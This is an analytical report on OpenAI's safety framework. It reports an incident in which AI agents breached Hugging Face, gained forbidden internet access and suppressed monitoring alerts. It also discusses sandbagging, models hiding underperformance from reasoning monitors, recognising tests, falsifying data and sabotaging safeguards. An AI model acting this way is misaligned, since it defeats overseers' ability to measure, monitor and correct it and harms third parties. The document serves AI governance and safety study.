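METR's investigation did not cover the agents' earlier misbehaviour during training, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. The investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the records, and describe those as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any other removals important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in credits to use OpenAI's models for the work. The report's totals are probably a good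 guide to the scale of the incident, but its account of the agents' motives involves more interpretation.

### Where monitoring was missing

OpenAI had been monitoring its models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in a significant majority of internal use of coding agents, but it did not monitor the evaluations that led to the breach. In its August statement on pacing development, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools" (inference means running a model rather than training it). It had concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do.

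Disabling refusals during the test made sense, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack a practice target. There was less reason to leave out monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect the model's score.

OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to train its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same benchmark. OpenAI therefore already had protections that might have helped, but it had not used them in these tests.

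Better monitoring would not have been enough without a better response, because OpenAI's staff had warnings but did not understand how serious they were. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Version 2's suggested evidence for oversight includes studies showing that people reliably act on alerts before significant harm occurs.

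In October, OpenAI reported that agents in ordinary internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone notes in describing the state's complaint. Version 2's rule on large-scale internal deployment was written to prevent a very similar danger.

### Is an evaluation an internal deployment?

By July, OpenAI's argument from February was much harder to make. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were. Even on OpenAI's reading of Version 2, a model with that ability and High cyber capability would need safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Whether that rule covered the ExploitGym runs depends on whether an evaluation counts as a deployment.

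Version 2 gives some reason to think that testing a model does not count as deploying it. OpenAI must test a model "prior to deployment", which implies that the two are different. If every test were a deployment, OpenAI might need a Safeguards Report before it could run the tests that show whether a model has reached High. OpenAI also described the runs as "routine testing" and contrasted them with its production environments.

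The circular problem does not arise for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, because OpenAI was already treating it as High in cybersecurity and did not need another test to find out whether safeguards might be necessary. For a new model, OpenAI could begin with a small test in an especially secure environment and rely on the system architecture claim.

The rule's purpose also suggests that it covers evaluations. OpenAI was worried about models bypassing sandboxes and monitoring, which an agent can do while writing code for an employee or taking a test. An evaluation of hacking skills may be more dangerous than office work because staff give the agent difficult targets and remove some of its usual restraints.

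The incident also shows that whether use counts as "large-scale" depends on what is measured. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, but METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. The number of users alone seems a poor measure of scale.

OpenAI probably did not intend the rule to cover evaluations, and the text does not clearly include them. If so, the company could run a very large number of skilled hacking agents in evaluations without the misalignment safeguards it would need for widespread office use of the same model.

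Two experts, Calvin and Johnston, told Nolan that the model appeared to have reached the Critical level, which would require the stricter step of halting development. Johnston acknowledged that the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack would qualify. The model could plausibly have reached Critical by the other route, new kinds of attack on hardened targets, because OpenAI's technical report states that the incident showed agents could successfully attack "hardened production environments". But hundreds of agents worked together, and Version 2 does not specify whether their combined abilities count as those of one model. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level.

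The monitoring rules OpenAI has had since August cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They apply however many people or agents are involved, so OpenAI can apply them without deciding what counts as deployment.

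## The AI self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards for internal use depends on a model's hacking ability. Version 2 has no equivalent rule for models that are good at AI research, although such models have their main effect inside the company. A model that speeds up research works with OpenAI's own code, staff and computing clusters, and can help build a more powerful successor before customers know about it. The harm from a model that helps someone build a weapon occurs outside the company, usually after the model is released or stolen.

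If models took over all of AI development, each generation would build a better one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to Fortune (2026), some people think RSI could produce a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear that alignment would fall behind other capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned RSI safely and cannot assume that safety work will keep pace.

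### From Model Autonomy to self-improvement

The beta framework's Model Autonomy category covered both research ability and the ability to escape and survive without people, and a model could reach Critical through either. A model reached High if it could carry out open-ended machine-learning tasks on a production codebase.

These abilities can develop separately. A model might be very good at designing training runs but very bad at earning money to rent servers, and a single rating would not show which danger it posed. OpenAI split the category in Version 2, arguing that self-improvement needs different tests and could cause a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in capabilities, with harm that might be impossible to reverse.

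"Hard-to-track" is an awkward description, because a capability must be measurable to become a Tracked Category. OpenAI's thresholds refer mostly to the effect of research skill on the pace of progress, which may be hard to observe, though OpenAI could argue that the skill itself is testable.

In the beta, the High level described work that a model could do. It now describes how much a model helps people. A model could meet either definition first. A cheap, fast model that finishes only small tasks might transform everyone's work without meeting the beta's definition. A model that can complete a large project alone, but at enormous cost, might meet the beta's definition while helping very few researchers.

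The consequences of a High rating also changed. The beta barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored High after safety measures, but Version 2 allows it. Under the beta, safety measures could hardly have lowered the score in this category, because the engineering skill that makes a model dangerous is also what customers pay for.

Version 2 appears to set a higher bar for the Critical level than the beta did. In 2023, a model that could do competent research alone, at the pace of ordinary staff, would have been Critical. Since 2025, a model has had to be superhuman or make progress five times faster to qualify. The difference may not last long in practice, since a company with one competent artificial researcher can run thousands of copies.

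### One assistant for every researcher

In Version 2, a model reaches the High threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against those researchers' position in 2024.

The fixed 2024 baseline is useful because small gains from one model to the next still add up. The drawback is that OpenAI can't recreate 2024 conditions, so it has to estimate what its researchers would achieve today without their agents.

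OpenAI did not say how much faster a researcher becomes with such an assistant. A good engineer might double the output of someone who writes code all day, but add much less for someone waiting for a training run to finish. The Critical level is defined by a fivefold speedup, but the High level has no figure, so the gap between them can't be measured.

The word "impact" is also ambiguous. The more sensible reading is that High refers to the effect a model would have if all of OpenAI's researchers used it. Under that reading, OpenAI can and should judge whether a model is High before a wide internal rollout. Under the literal reading, a brilliant model that only ten people may use has little impact on the researchers as a whole. OpenAI could then keep a model below High by restricting access, and would learn that it had crossed the threshold only after giving it to everyone.

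### Five times faster

OpenAI equates the Critical level with fully automated AI research and development, and gives two ways to recognise it. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, and the pace must last for "several months".

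If four weeks is one fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, a generation then took 20 weeks. This roughly matches the example, since OpenAI released the full version of o1 in early December 2024 and o3 in mid-April 2025, 19 weeks later. The table shows what happens while the company waits to see whether the faster pace lasts.

| Time at the faster pace | Generations | Equivalent time at the 2024 pace |
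|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 | 20 weeks |
| 13 weeks (three months) | 3.25 | 65 weeks, or 15 months |
| 26 weeks (six months) | 6.5 | 130 weeks, or two and a half years |

If "several" means three, OpenAI would therefore have completed about three generations, and made well over a year of progress at the 2024 pace, before the lagging indicator confirmed that a model had reached Critical and triggered the duty to halt development. By then, OpenAI's latest model would be about three generations beyond the one that began the acceleration, and safeguards designed for that earlier model might not work on it.

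The table is based on a steady pace, but the worry about RSI is that the pace will increase. If the first generation takes four weeks and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the fifth would be complete after about 13.4 weeks. Shortages of computing power and the time needed to train large models would probably prevent such a smooth acceleration, but even a milder one would make the delay more serious.

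Another problem with the lagging indicator is that OpenAI can observe it only by using the model for research over several months. A company can test for most dangerous capabilities in a sealed environment before giving staff access to the model, but here the evidence comes from the same activity that creates the risk.

OpenAI would also have to show that the model was "causing" the improvement. A company that doubles its computing power and hires more researchers should make faster progress anyway. In its 2026 account of its own research, OpenAI reported that experiments per researcher had risen along with the use of agents, but cautioned that its available computing power had also grown significantly. The same difficulty would affect any claim about whether a model had made research five times faster.

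These objections matter less if the leading indicator works, because either indicator is enough to meet the threshold. But OpenAI did not say whether "superhuman" means better than a typical research scientist or better than the best one, or whether a model must excel at every part of the job. A model could be far better than any person at debugging and still choose poor research questions.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggests that testing for the Critical level is less developed for self-improvement than for other categories. The list has sections on tests of Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it has only tests of High capability and "additional informational assessments". The Safety Advisory Group can still judge a model Critical from other evidence, but without a defined test, early warning depends on the group recognising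 that a model is a superhuman scientist.

### What a High rating requires

A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls that meet the High standard. Version 2 doesn't limit how many staff or agents may use the model or what work they may give it.

Version 2 describes the High level as a milestone on the way to Critical and a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". OpenAI wants large investments in safety research, operations and security to be in place by the time a model reaches Critical, so it reasons that it must have made significant progress on all of them by High.

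This is a sensible way to plan, because large security projects and new research methods take years. But OpenAI names three kinds of investment in its reasoning and requires only security for a High model. It could therefore cross the threshold with its safety research far behind schedule and still comply.

Security is a reasonable place to start because a rival company or government that steals a model good at AI research can also use it to help build the next model, and so could keep benefiting from the theft.

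There is also a case for leaving out the rest. People can check the code of a model that works as their engineering assistant, and the severe harms Version 2 covers would probably require much more than engineering assistance. Restrictions on internal use would also slow safety researchers, who use the same agents as everyone else. OpenAI said it is pursuing automated research partly because an automated researcher could also work on alignment and defences against dangerous AI.

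The main objection is that an AI research assistant has unusually good opportunities to weaken the controls on later models. It may write the code that trains a successor, build the tests that measure its honesty or look for faults in the monitoring system. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model trained with significant supervision from other models. If the supervising models are subtly misaligned, they could pass the problem on. Security controls designed to stop thieves might not detect this, because the supervising models would be doing authorized work.

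Human review offers some protection, but less as the volume of work grows. If a model can find a bug that took an experienced researcher days to solve, it can probably also write one that would take days to find.

Version 2 requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise "the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys a High model, and this general rule might fill part of the gap. The framework describes that risk in detail for biology and cybersecurity, but the entry under the same heading for self-improvement at High describes the investments OpenAI needs to make. It does not say how anyone would be harmed, so it is unclear what the safeguards would have to prevent. OpenAI could probably satisfy the general rule with the security controls alone.

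The security requirement for a High self-improvement rating adds little when a model is dangerous in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, was the first model to receive that rating, and it is also rated High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. The biology rating alone already required High-standard security, so the self-improvement rating added no new security requirement.

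The cybersecurity category also triggers the misalignment safeguards that the self-improvement category lacks. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI explained that the framework required safeguards for internal deployment because of the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. The same should be true of GPT-6.2 Astra. But a model trained mainly for research, with strong engineering skills but hacking ability below High, could help design OpenAI's next system without the framework requiring any misalignment safeguards. This combination is less likely because general programming skill also helps with hacking, but a company could produce it deliberately by removing cyber knowledge from a research model.

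OpenAI did more for GPT-6.2 Astra than a High self-improvement rating required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the company strengthened its monitoring and checked the model's alignment. He thinks these steps have some value but does not expect them to be enough in the situations that matter most. OpenAI's own findings partly support his concern, since in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its reasoning than GPT-6 Astra was.

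In a complaint, California nonprofits ask a court to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The complaint names legal entities from five groups of AI developers. EconoTimes and *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) summarised it in November. Version 2 has no comparable restriction below the Critical level.

### How OpenAI measures research ability

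OpenAI's earlier tests included machine-learning engineering problems, attempts to replicate published AI papers, and code changes that its own engineers had made. By the launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had adopted longer and more realistic tasks. It explained in the GPT-6 Astra card that one older test, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming too easy. Another, OPQA, turned out to contain problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions, which made its scores hard to interpret.

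The new set has five tests.

| Test | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Make the training of a small language model faster on one graphics chip |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing open-source model in five hours on one chip |
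| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 data-science and machine-learning competition problems |

The debugging test is the closest to researchers' ordinary work. Experienced OpenAI staff had needed hours or days to solve each bug. OpenAI expects debugging skill to be an early sign of wider research ability. Bugs waste computing power and delay experiments, and finding them often requires searching through a lot of information without building anything new. In six tasks, the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. These tasks therefore measure a skill that is useful for safety research as well as for speeding up research in general.

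GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs, which was below the indicative threshold for High. The threshold must therefore have been at least 33 bugs, so the model was between one and nine short. The score is also imprecise because the test has so few bugs. If they are a fair sample of OpenAI's debugging work, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 63% to 88%. The test alone could not reliably distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it.

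In the NanoGPT test, a model's score is the percentage of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautioned that success on a small model does not show an ability to design and run training at the largest scale.

PostTrainBench Lite tests an agent on the later stage of training, in which developers turn a raw model into a useful one. The agent chooses the training data and methods for 12 combinations of a base model and a benchmark. It scores zero if it leaves the base model unchanged and one if its model matches a version that professionals have trained to follow instructions. For example, if the base model gets 20% on a benchmark and the professionally trained version gets 70%, an agent whose model reaches 55% scores 0.7. Another model checks for cheating,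 such as training on the answers, and reduces the score to zero if it finds any.

None of these tests requires a model to replicate a paper. The biology chapter of the same card includes a partial substitute, in which the nonprofit SecureBio tested whether agents could rebuild AI models for biology from published descriptions. A version of GPT-6 Astra with refusals largely removed reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. The tasks involve AI research as well as biology, and the gain was substantial, but six tasks is a small sample.

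A larger problem is that the tests measure what a model can do by itself, while the High threshold concerns how much it helps a person. An agent that gets stuck after doing most of a task would fail a test but could still save a researcher several hours. A model might also pass every test but have little effect because OpenAI lacks the computing power to run more experiments. Version 2 leaves the Safety Advisory Group to judge what test scores imply about a model's effect on OpenAI's staff.

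### The ratings from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

For more than a year and a half, OpenAI rated every model it released below High in AI self-improvement. The announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first externally deployed model to reach High implies that no earlier release had, including those between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that all three models in that family were below High, although OpenAI treated them as High in biology and cybersecurity.

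| Model | Publication of rating | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | From August 2025 | No released model at High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High |

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, but only one of them, Astra, reached High in self-improvement. Mowshowitz was not surprised by Astra's rating and praised OpenAI for admitting it.

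The announcement covers only models that OpenAI deploys externally. The company might have had an internal model that reached High earlier, such as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or a research system it never meant to sell. No public evidence shows that it did, but Version 2 would not have required OpenAI to announce one. Because the category's main effect is internal, the date staff first had a High model is more informative than the date customers did. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it, so staff must have had a High model before November 17.

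### How much research do the models do?

Three days after it published the rating of GPT-6 Astra as below High, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same report, OpenAI described how quickly the use of coding agents had grown:

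- In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the total for agents had been lower than the total for people.
- The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI started counting in January 2025.
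- Researchers asked fewer technical questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions for them.

Agents accounted for about three quarters of the combined working hours, but not necessarily three quarters of the research. An agent can spend hours on an approach that a person would reject in minutes, and several agents may work on versions of the same problem. The totals also hide large differences between people, since the heaviest users spend more than ten times as much as the median.

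OpenAI found that agents succeeded more often in July than in January across several levels of difficulty, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced, and people continued to set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

It is hard to say whether this already amounted to a mid-career engineer for every researcher. The word "intern" suggests something less, and OpenAI may have meant the two descriptions to be consistent. But an intern who can finish work that takes a skilled researcher several days is unusually capable, and a real engineer also needs occasional direction. At customer prices, the median researcher's use of agents would cost about $150,000 over 250 working days. That is roughly what a human assistant costs, though it shows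 only that researchers use the tool heavily.

The September rating was defensible, but it was a close call. GPT-6 Astra had missed the threshold on a relevant test, and the figures on agent use cover all the coding tools OpenAI's staff had, including older models. Still, those figures make it hard to believe that the company was far below High. The rating would have been easier to judge if OpenAI had compared the figures directly with the threshold, for instance by estimating how long the same research would have taken in 2024.

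OpenAI has declared the High threshold met. The Critical threshold still seems some way off on the public evidence. A simple calculation shows why agents can do a lot of work without making research five times faster. Let *p* be the share of a project's original time spent on work that agents speed up, and *s* the factor by which they speed it up. If the steps happen one after another, the whole project becomes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

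If agents do half of a 20-week project ten times faster, the other half still takes ten weeks, so the project takes 11 weeks and the speed-up is about 1.8 times. To finish in four weeks, agents would have to do about 89% of the original work at the same tenfold speed. Even if they worked instantly, they would have to do 80% of it. OpenAI similarly warns in its report that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the next bottlenecks. Progress could speed up quickly once agents can do those tasks too.

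OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 16 months after it announced its first High model. It says the system would work under human supervision, which might keep it formally below Critical, because Version 2 equates that level with fully automated research. But a system that ran most of the research process could make progress five times faster even if people approved its plans daily, and the lagging indicator would then apply.

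OpenAI has said that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that it will slow or stop work it cannot make safe enough. It also wants the law to require AI companies to track their progress toward RSI publicly, and promises to keep publishing its own measurements in the meantime. Regular figures would help outsiders notice an acceleration before several months had passed, particularly if OpenAI reported how long each new generation of models took to build.

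## The Research Categories: autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards

When OpenAI split the beta's Model Autonomy category, only self-improvement kept its thresholds. A model's abilities to work alone for long periods and to survive outside the company became Research Categories, alongside sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

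The Research Categories cover areas that worry OpenAI but don't meet its criteria for tracking. In Version 2, OpenAI promises to work out how they could lead to severe harm, develop better measurements and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". The SAG receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes to internal practice or to the framework.

In the beta framework, OpenAI planned to search for "unknown unknowns" and add new categories of risk as they emerged. The Research Categories cover dangers the company has already recognised but can't yet measure well.

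### The test for tracking

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's safety framework for its five criteria. A capability must meet all of them to become a Tracked Category:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible route leads to harm on the scale the framework covers.
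- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available around 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm as soon as it happens, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI's reasons for not tracking the five areas differ. It considered its threat models for autonomy and replication too immature, though it wrote that both could qualify for tracking later. It can't fully study nuclear weapons because much of the necessary information is classified. The likely reason for not tracking sandbagging and undermining safeguards is that neither directly causes severe harm, though both make other dangers harder to detect or control.

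The measurability criterion works badly for sandbagging because a model that is good at distorting test results is hard to measure. The problem could become more serious without becoming easier to track.

### Definitions and responses

Version 2 lists a "potential response" for each category.

| Research Category | What the model can do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, without human direction, that is enough to cause harm of the kind described at the High level | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a report on misalignment safeguards |
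| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in tests than in real conditions, making the tests invalid | Use testing methods that overcome it, or a "conservative upper bound" on the model's true results |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm | Convert the area to a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Weaken its own safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it or sabotaging safety code | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require safeguards that withstand this behaviour |
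| Nuclear and Radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or help develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

The definition of long-range autonomy overlaps with the Tracked Categories. OpenAI's example is a cyberattack, and a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack alone may already be High in cybersecurity. But the definition also covers attacks that depend on deceiving people, which a model might manage without being an expert hacker. OpenAI planned to decide later how the long-range autonomy category should affect governance, including when internal use would require safeguards. In the meantime, it used the category to exempt GPT-5.3-Codex from misalignment safeguards.

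The definition of replication excludes models that use an ability from a Tracked Category, so a model that hacked its way out of the company would come under cybersecurity instead. This avoids counting one danger twice, but it also excludes the most obvious way to escape. For the remaining cases, the response is to amend the framework, and a model could copy itself before the amendment is finished.

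The definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards both require "ability and propensity", meaning that the model can do it and tends to. Read literally, the sandbagging definition excludes a model that sandbags expertly when told to but has never done so unprompted. The response for undermining safeguards is broader, applying to a "capability and/or propensity". That wording is better because a tendency may appear only in situations that nobody has tested.

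OpenAI noted that anyone building a nuclear weapon would need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model can't supply. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests and tests whether they do.

### A disloyal model below High

No Research Category can halt a model's development. OpenAI describes all five responses to these categories as "potential", and two of them apply only to models that are already High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

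Suppose OpenAI trains an agent for office and software work that can run a project for a week without help. During internal use, staff find that it has repeatedly weakened the code that monitors it and given false explanations. It scores below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

Version 2 would not require OpenAI to stop training the agent, restrict its internal use or apply the High security standard. The misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use depend on a High cybersecurity rating, so they would not apply either. The SAG could recommend new precautions, but leadership could decline them.

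OpenAI could argue that this is reasonable. The framework deals with severe harm, and an agent with no dangerous abilities is unlikely to kill thousands of people however badly it behaves. A company also has ordinary reasons to withdraw a tool that sabotages its software.

But some of the damage could come later. If the agent leaves a flaw in the monitoring code, that code may eventually monitor a more capable model. The agent would not need to be skilled at hacking to leave the flaw, since OpenAI would have given it permission to edit the files.

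The agent's dishonesty is also a reason to doubt its scores. The response for sandbagging has no minimum capability level, so OpenAI could use it to re-examine whether the agent is below High. If a conservative estimate put the agent at High, security controls would apply, and the responses for autonomy and undermining safeguards might too. How OpenAI treats possible sandbagging could therefore decide whether most of the framework applies to the agent.

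The alignment tests OpenAI now uses for internal deployment would probably catch such an agent sooner, but no rule about Research Categories requires these tests.

### Why sandbagging threatens every threshold

A requirement that takes effect at a measured level of capability fails if the model can lower its own test scores. OpenAI could then train a model with Critical capability, or give staff access to one with High capability, while believing that it was complying with the framework. The problem is worse for unreleased models, because they have no customers who might discover abilities that the tests missed.

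In an experiment described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, researchers told the model to underperform on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. That drop would have taken the model below a hypothetical threshold of 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, could lower its score by the same amount but hid this much less well.

OpenAI already calculates an upper bound to account for refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on a 60-question biology test, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. This correction is sensible because testers can see when a model has declined to answer.

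Sandbagging is harder to correct for because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. If evaluators treated every wrong answer as possibly deliberate, they would have to count all 60 answers as correct. Any model would then pass any test, so the bound would be useless.

A more practical approach is to add a safety margin to the model's score. GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs in the research debugging test, between one and nine short of the High threshold. The 15.9-point drop from the sandbagging experiment equals about six and a half bugs on this test. Adding that would raise the score to 38 or 39, above most of the possible thresholds.

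Nobody has shown that the model held back on the debugging test, and a margin taken from multiple-choice questions may not suit a coding task. The calculation shows how much could depend on the margin, but Version 2 does not specify how large it should be or what evidence of sandbagging OpenAI needs before applying one.

OpenAI can also compare a model with its predecessors. On one older protein design test, GPT-6 Astra scored zero, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A version of GPT-6 Astra trained not to refuse also scored zero. OpenAI did not attribute the result to sandbagging, and it retired the test after finding that some earlier checkpoints had inferred part of the answer from a variable's name. Still, an unexplained fall in a stronger model's score is a good reason to investigate before accepting a low rating.

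OpenAI can instead assume the higher level whenever it can't rule that level out. It wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes done this. This approach can impose strict safeguards on a harmless model, but it avoids having to estimate exactly how much a model has concealed.

### What the 2026 tests found

Much of OpenAI's evidence on these problems comes from monitors that read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought. These monitors become less useful if a model can control what its chain of thought reveals, or can do difficult work without writing out any reasoning.

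The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The second and third rows come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, for passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
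| Length of maths problem it could solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of its reasoning caught, when told to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Share of simulated coding tasks in which its reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Serious misalignment flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

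The last row is encouraging, but the others suggest that OpenAI has become less able to tell whether a model is behaving well. AISI cautioned that GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included some of the maths problems, which would inflate its result.

The sandbagging results are the most worrying. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to hide its underperformance on a set of coding tasks, the monitor of its reasoning caught none of the cases. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught 2.1%, even though it also had access to the model's actions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

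These were tests of ability, in which researchers told the model to underperform. When they told it only that a monitor would read its reasoning, it did not hide its sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge questions. But in another experiment, just knowing about the monitor made its reasoning less revealing when it carried out an attack that researchers had requested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concluded that the company needs ways to check alignment that don't depend only on the chain of thought.

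Monitors that see actions as well as reasoning work much better against open sabotage. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to secretly sabotage copies of its internal services, a sensitive monitor designed for the test caught almost every attempt. OpenAI's regular system sometimes rated the danger too low to alert the security team immediately. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But a model that is sandbagging may simply give a wrong answer without taking any suspicious action.

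### Models that recognise a test

A model's good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model is aware of being tested. OpenAI has acknowledged in its alignment research that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests and could in future help models evade oversight during internal deployment.

Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In an earlier round, according to Forkast, Apollo had reported 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 figures suggest that the rate depends heavily on the version and the test, so comparisons between rounds are risky. All of these figures include only awareness that the model puts into words.

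In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it found so much awareness of being tested that it did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

METR (2026) had warned about this pattern in its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. One reason it gave was that OpenAI had reported attempts by a model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

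GPT-6 Astra fits the pattern, since it misbehaved less in most tests and was harder to monitor. It may still be better aligned. In the coding simulation, it received about 57% fewer serious flags even when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested. AISI also found no case in which it sabotaged AI safety research unprompted.

AISI got a worse result when it simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples, and still did so in 2 of 500 when the rules were more explicit. The model often suspected it was in a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour.

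OpenAI treats the model's underlying alignment as its main protection against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. This is reasonable as a goal, but much of the evidence for alignment comes from tests that the model may recognise and from reasoning that it can increasingly control. If monitoring gets worse, OpenAI also has less reason to trust its findings on alignment.

### Should OpenAI track these areas?

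OpenAI had a fair argument in 2025 for leaving these areas without thresholds. A threshold based on a poor test could halt harmless models and miss dangerous ones. It could also encourage the company to train away the visible signs of misbehaviour without fixing the cause. METR credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, because doing so could pressure a model to conceal its intentions. A rule that penalised suspicious reasoning could have the same effect.

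The argument is weaker now, at least for long-range autonomy. The Hugging Face breach showed a plausible route from autonomous agents to real damage, and no tool available in 2021 could have acted that way. OpenAI also has better measurements than it did in 2025. It could still argue that severity is unproven, since the breach caused far less harm than Version 2 covers, but the criterion requires only a plausible route to such harm.

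A threshold for undermining safeguards would be harder to set because the danger depends on which safeguards a company uses. A model that can fool a monitor of its reasoning may still be caught by one that sees its actions. OpenAI could instead require misalignment safeguards whenever a model tends to undermine safeguards in serious cases, regardless of its level in the Tracked Categories, which would cover a disloyal office agent.

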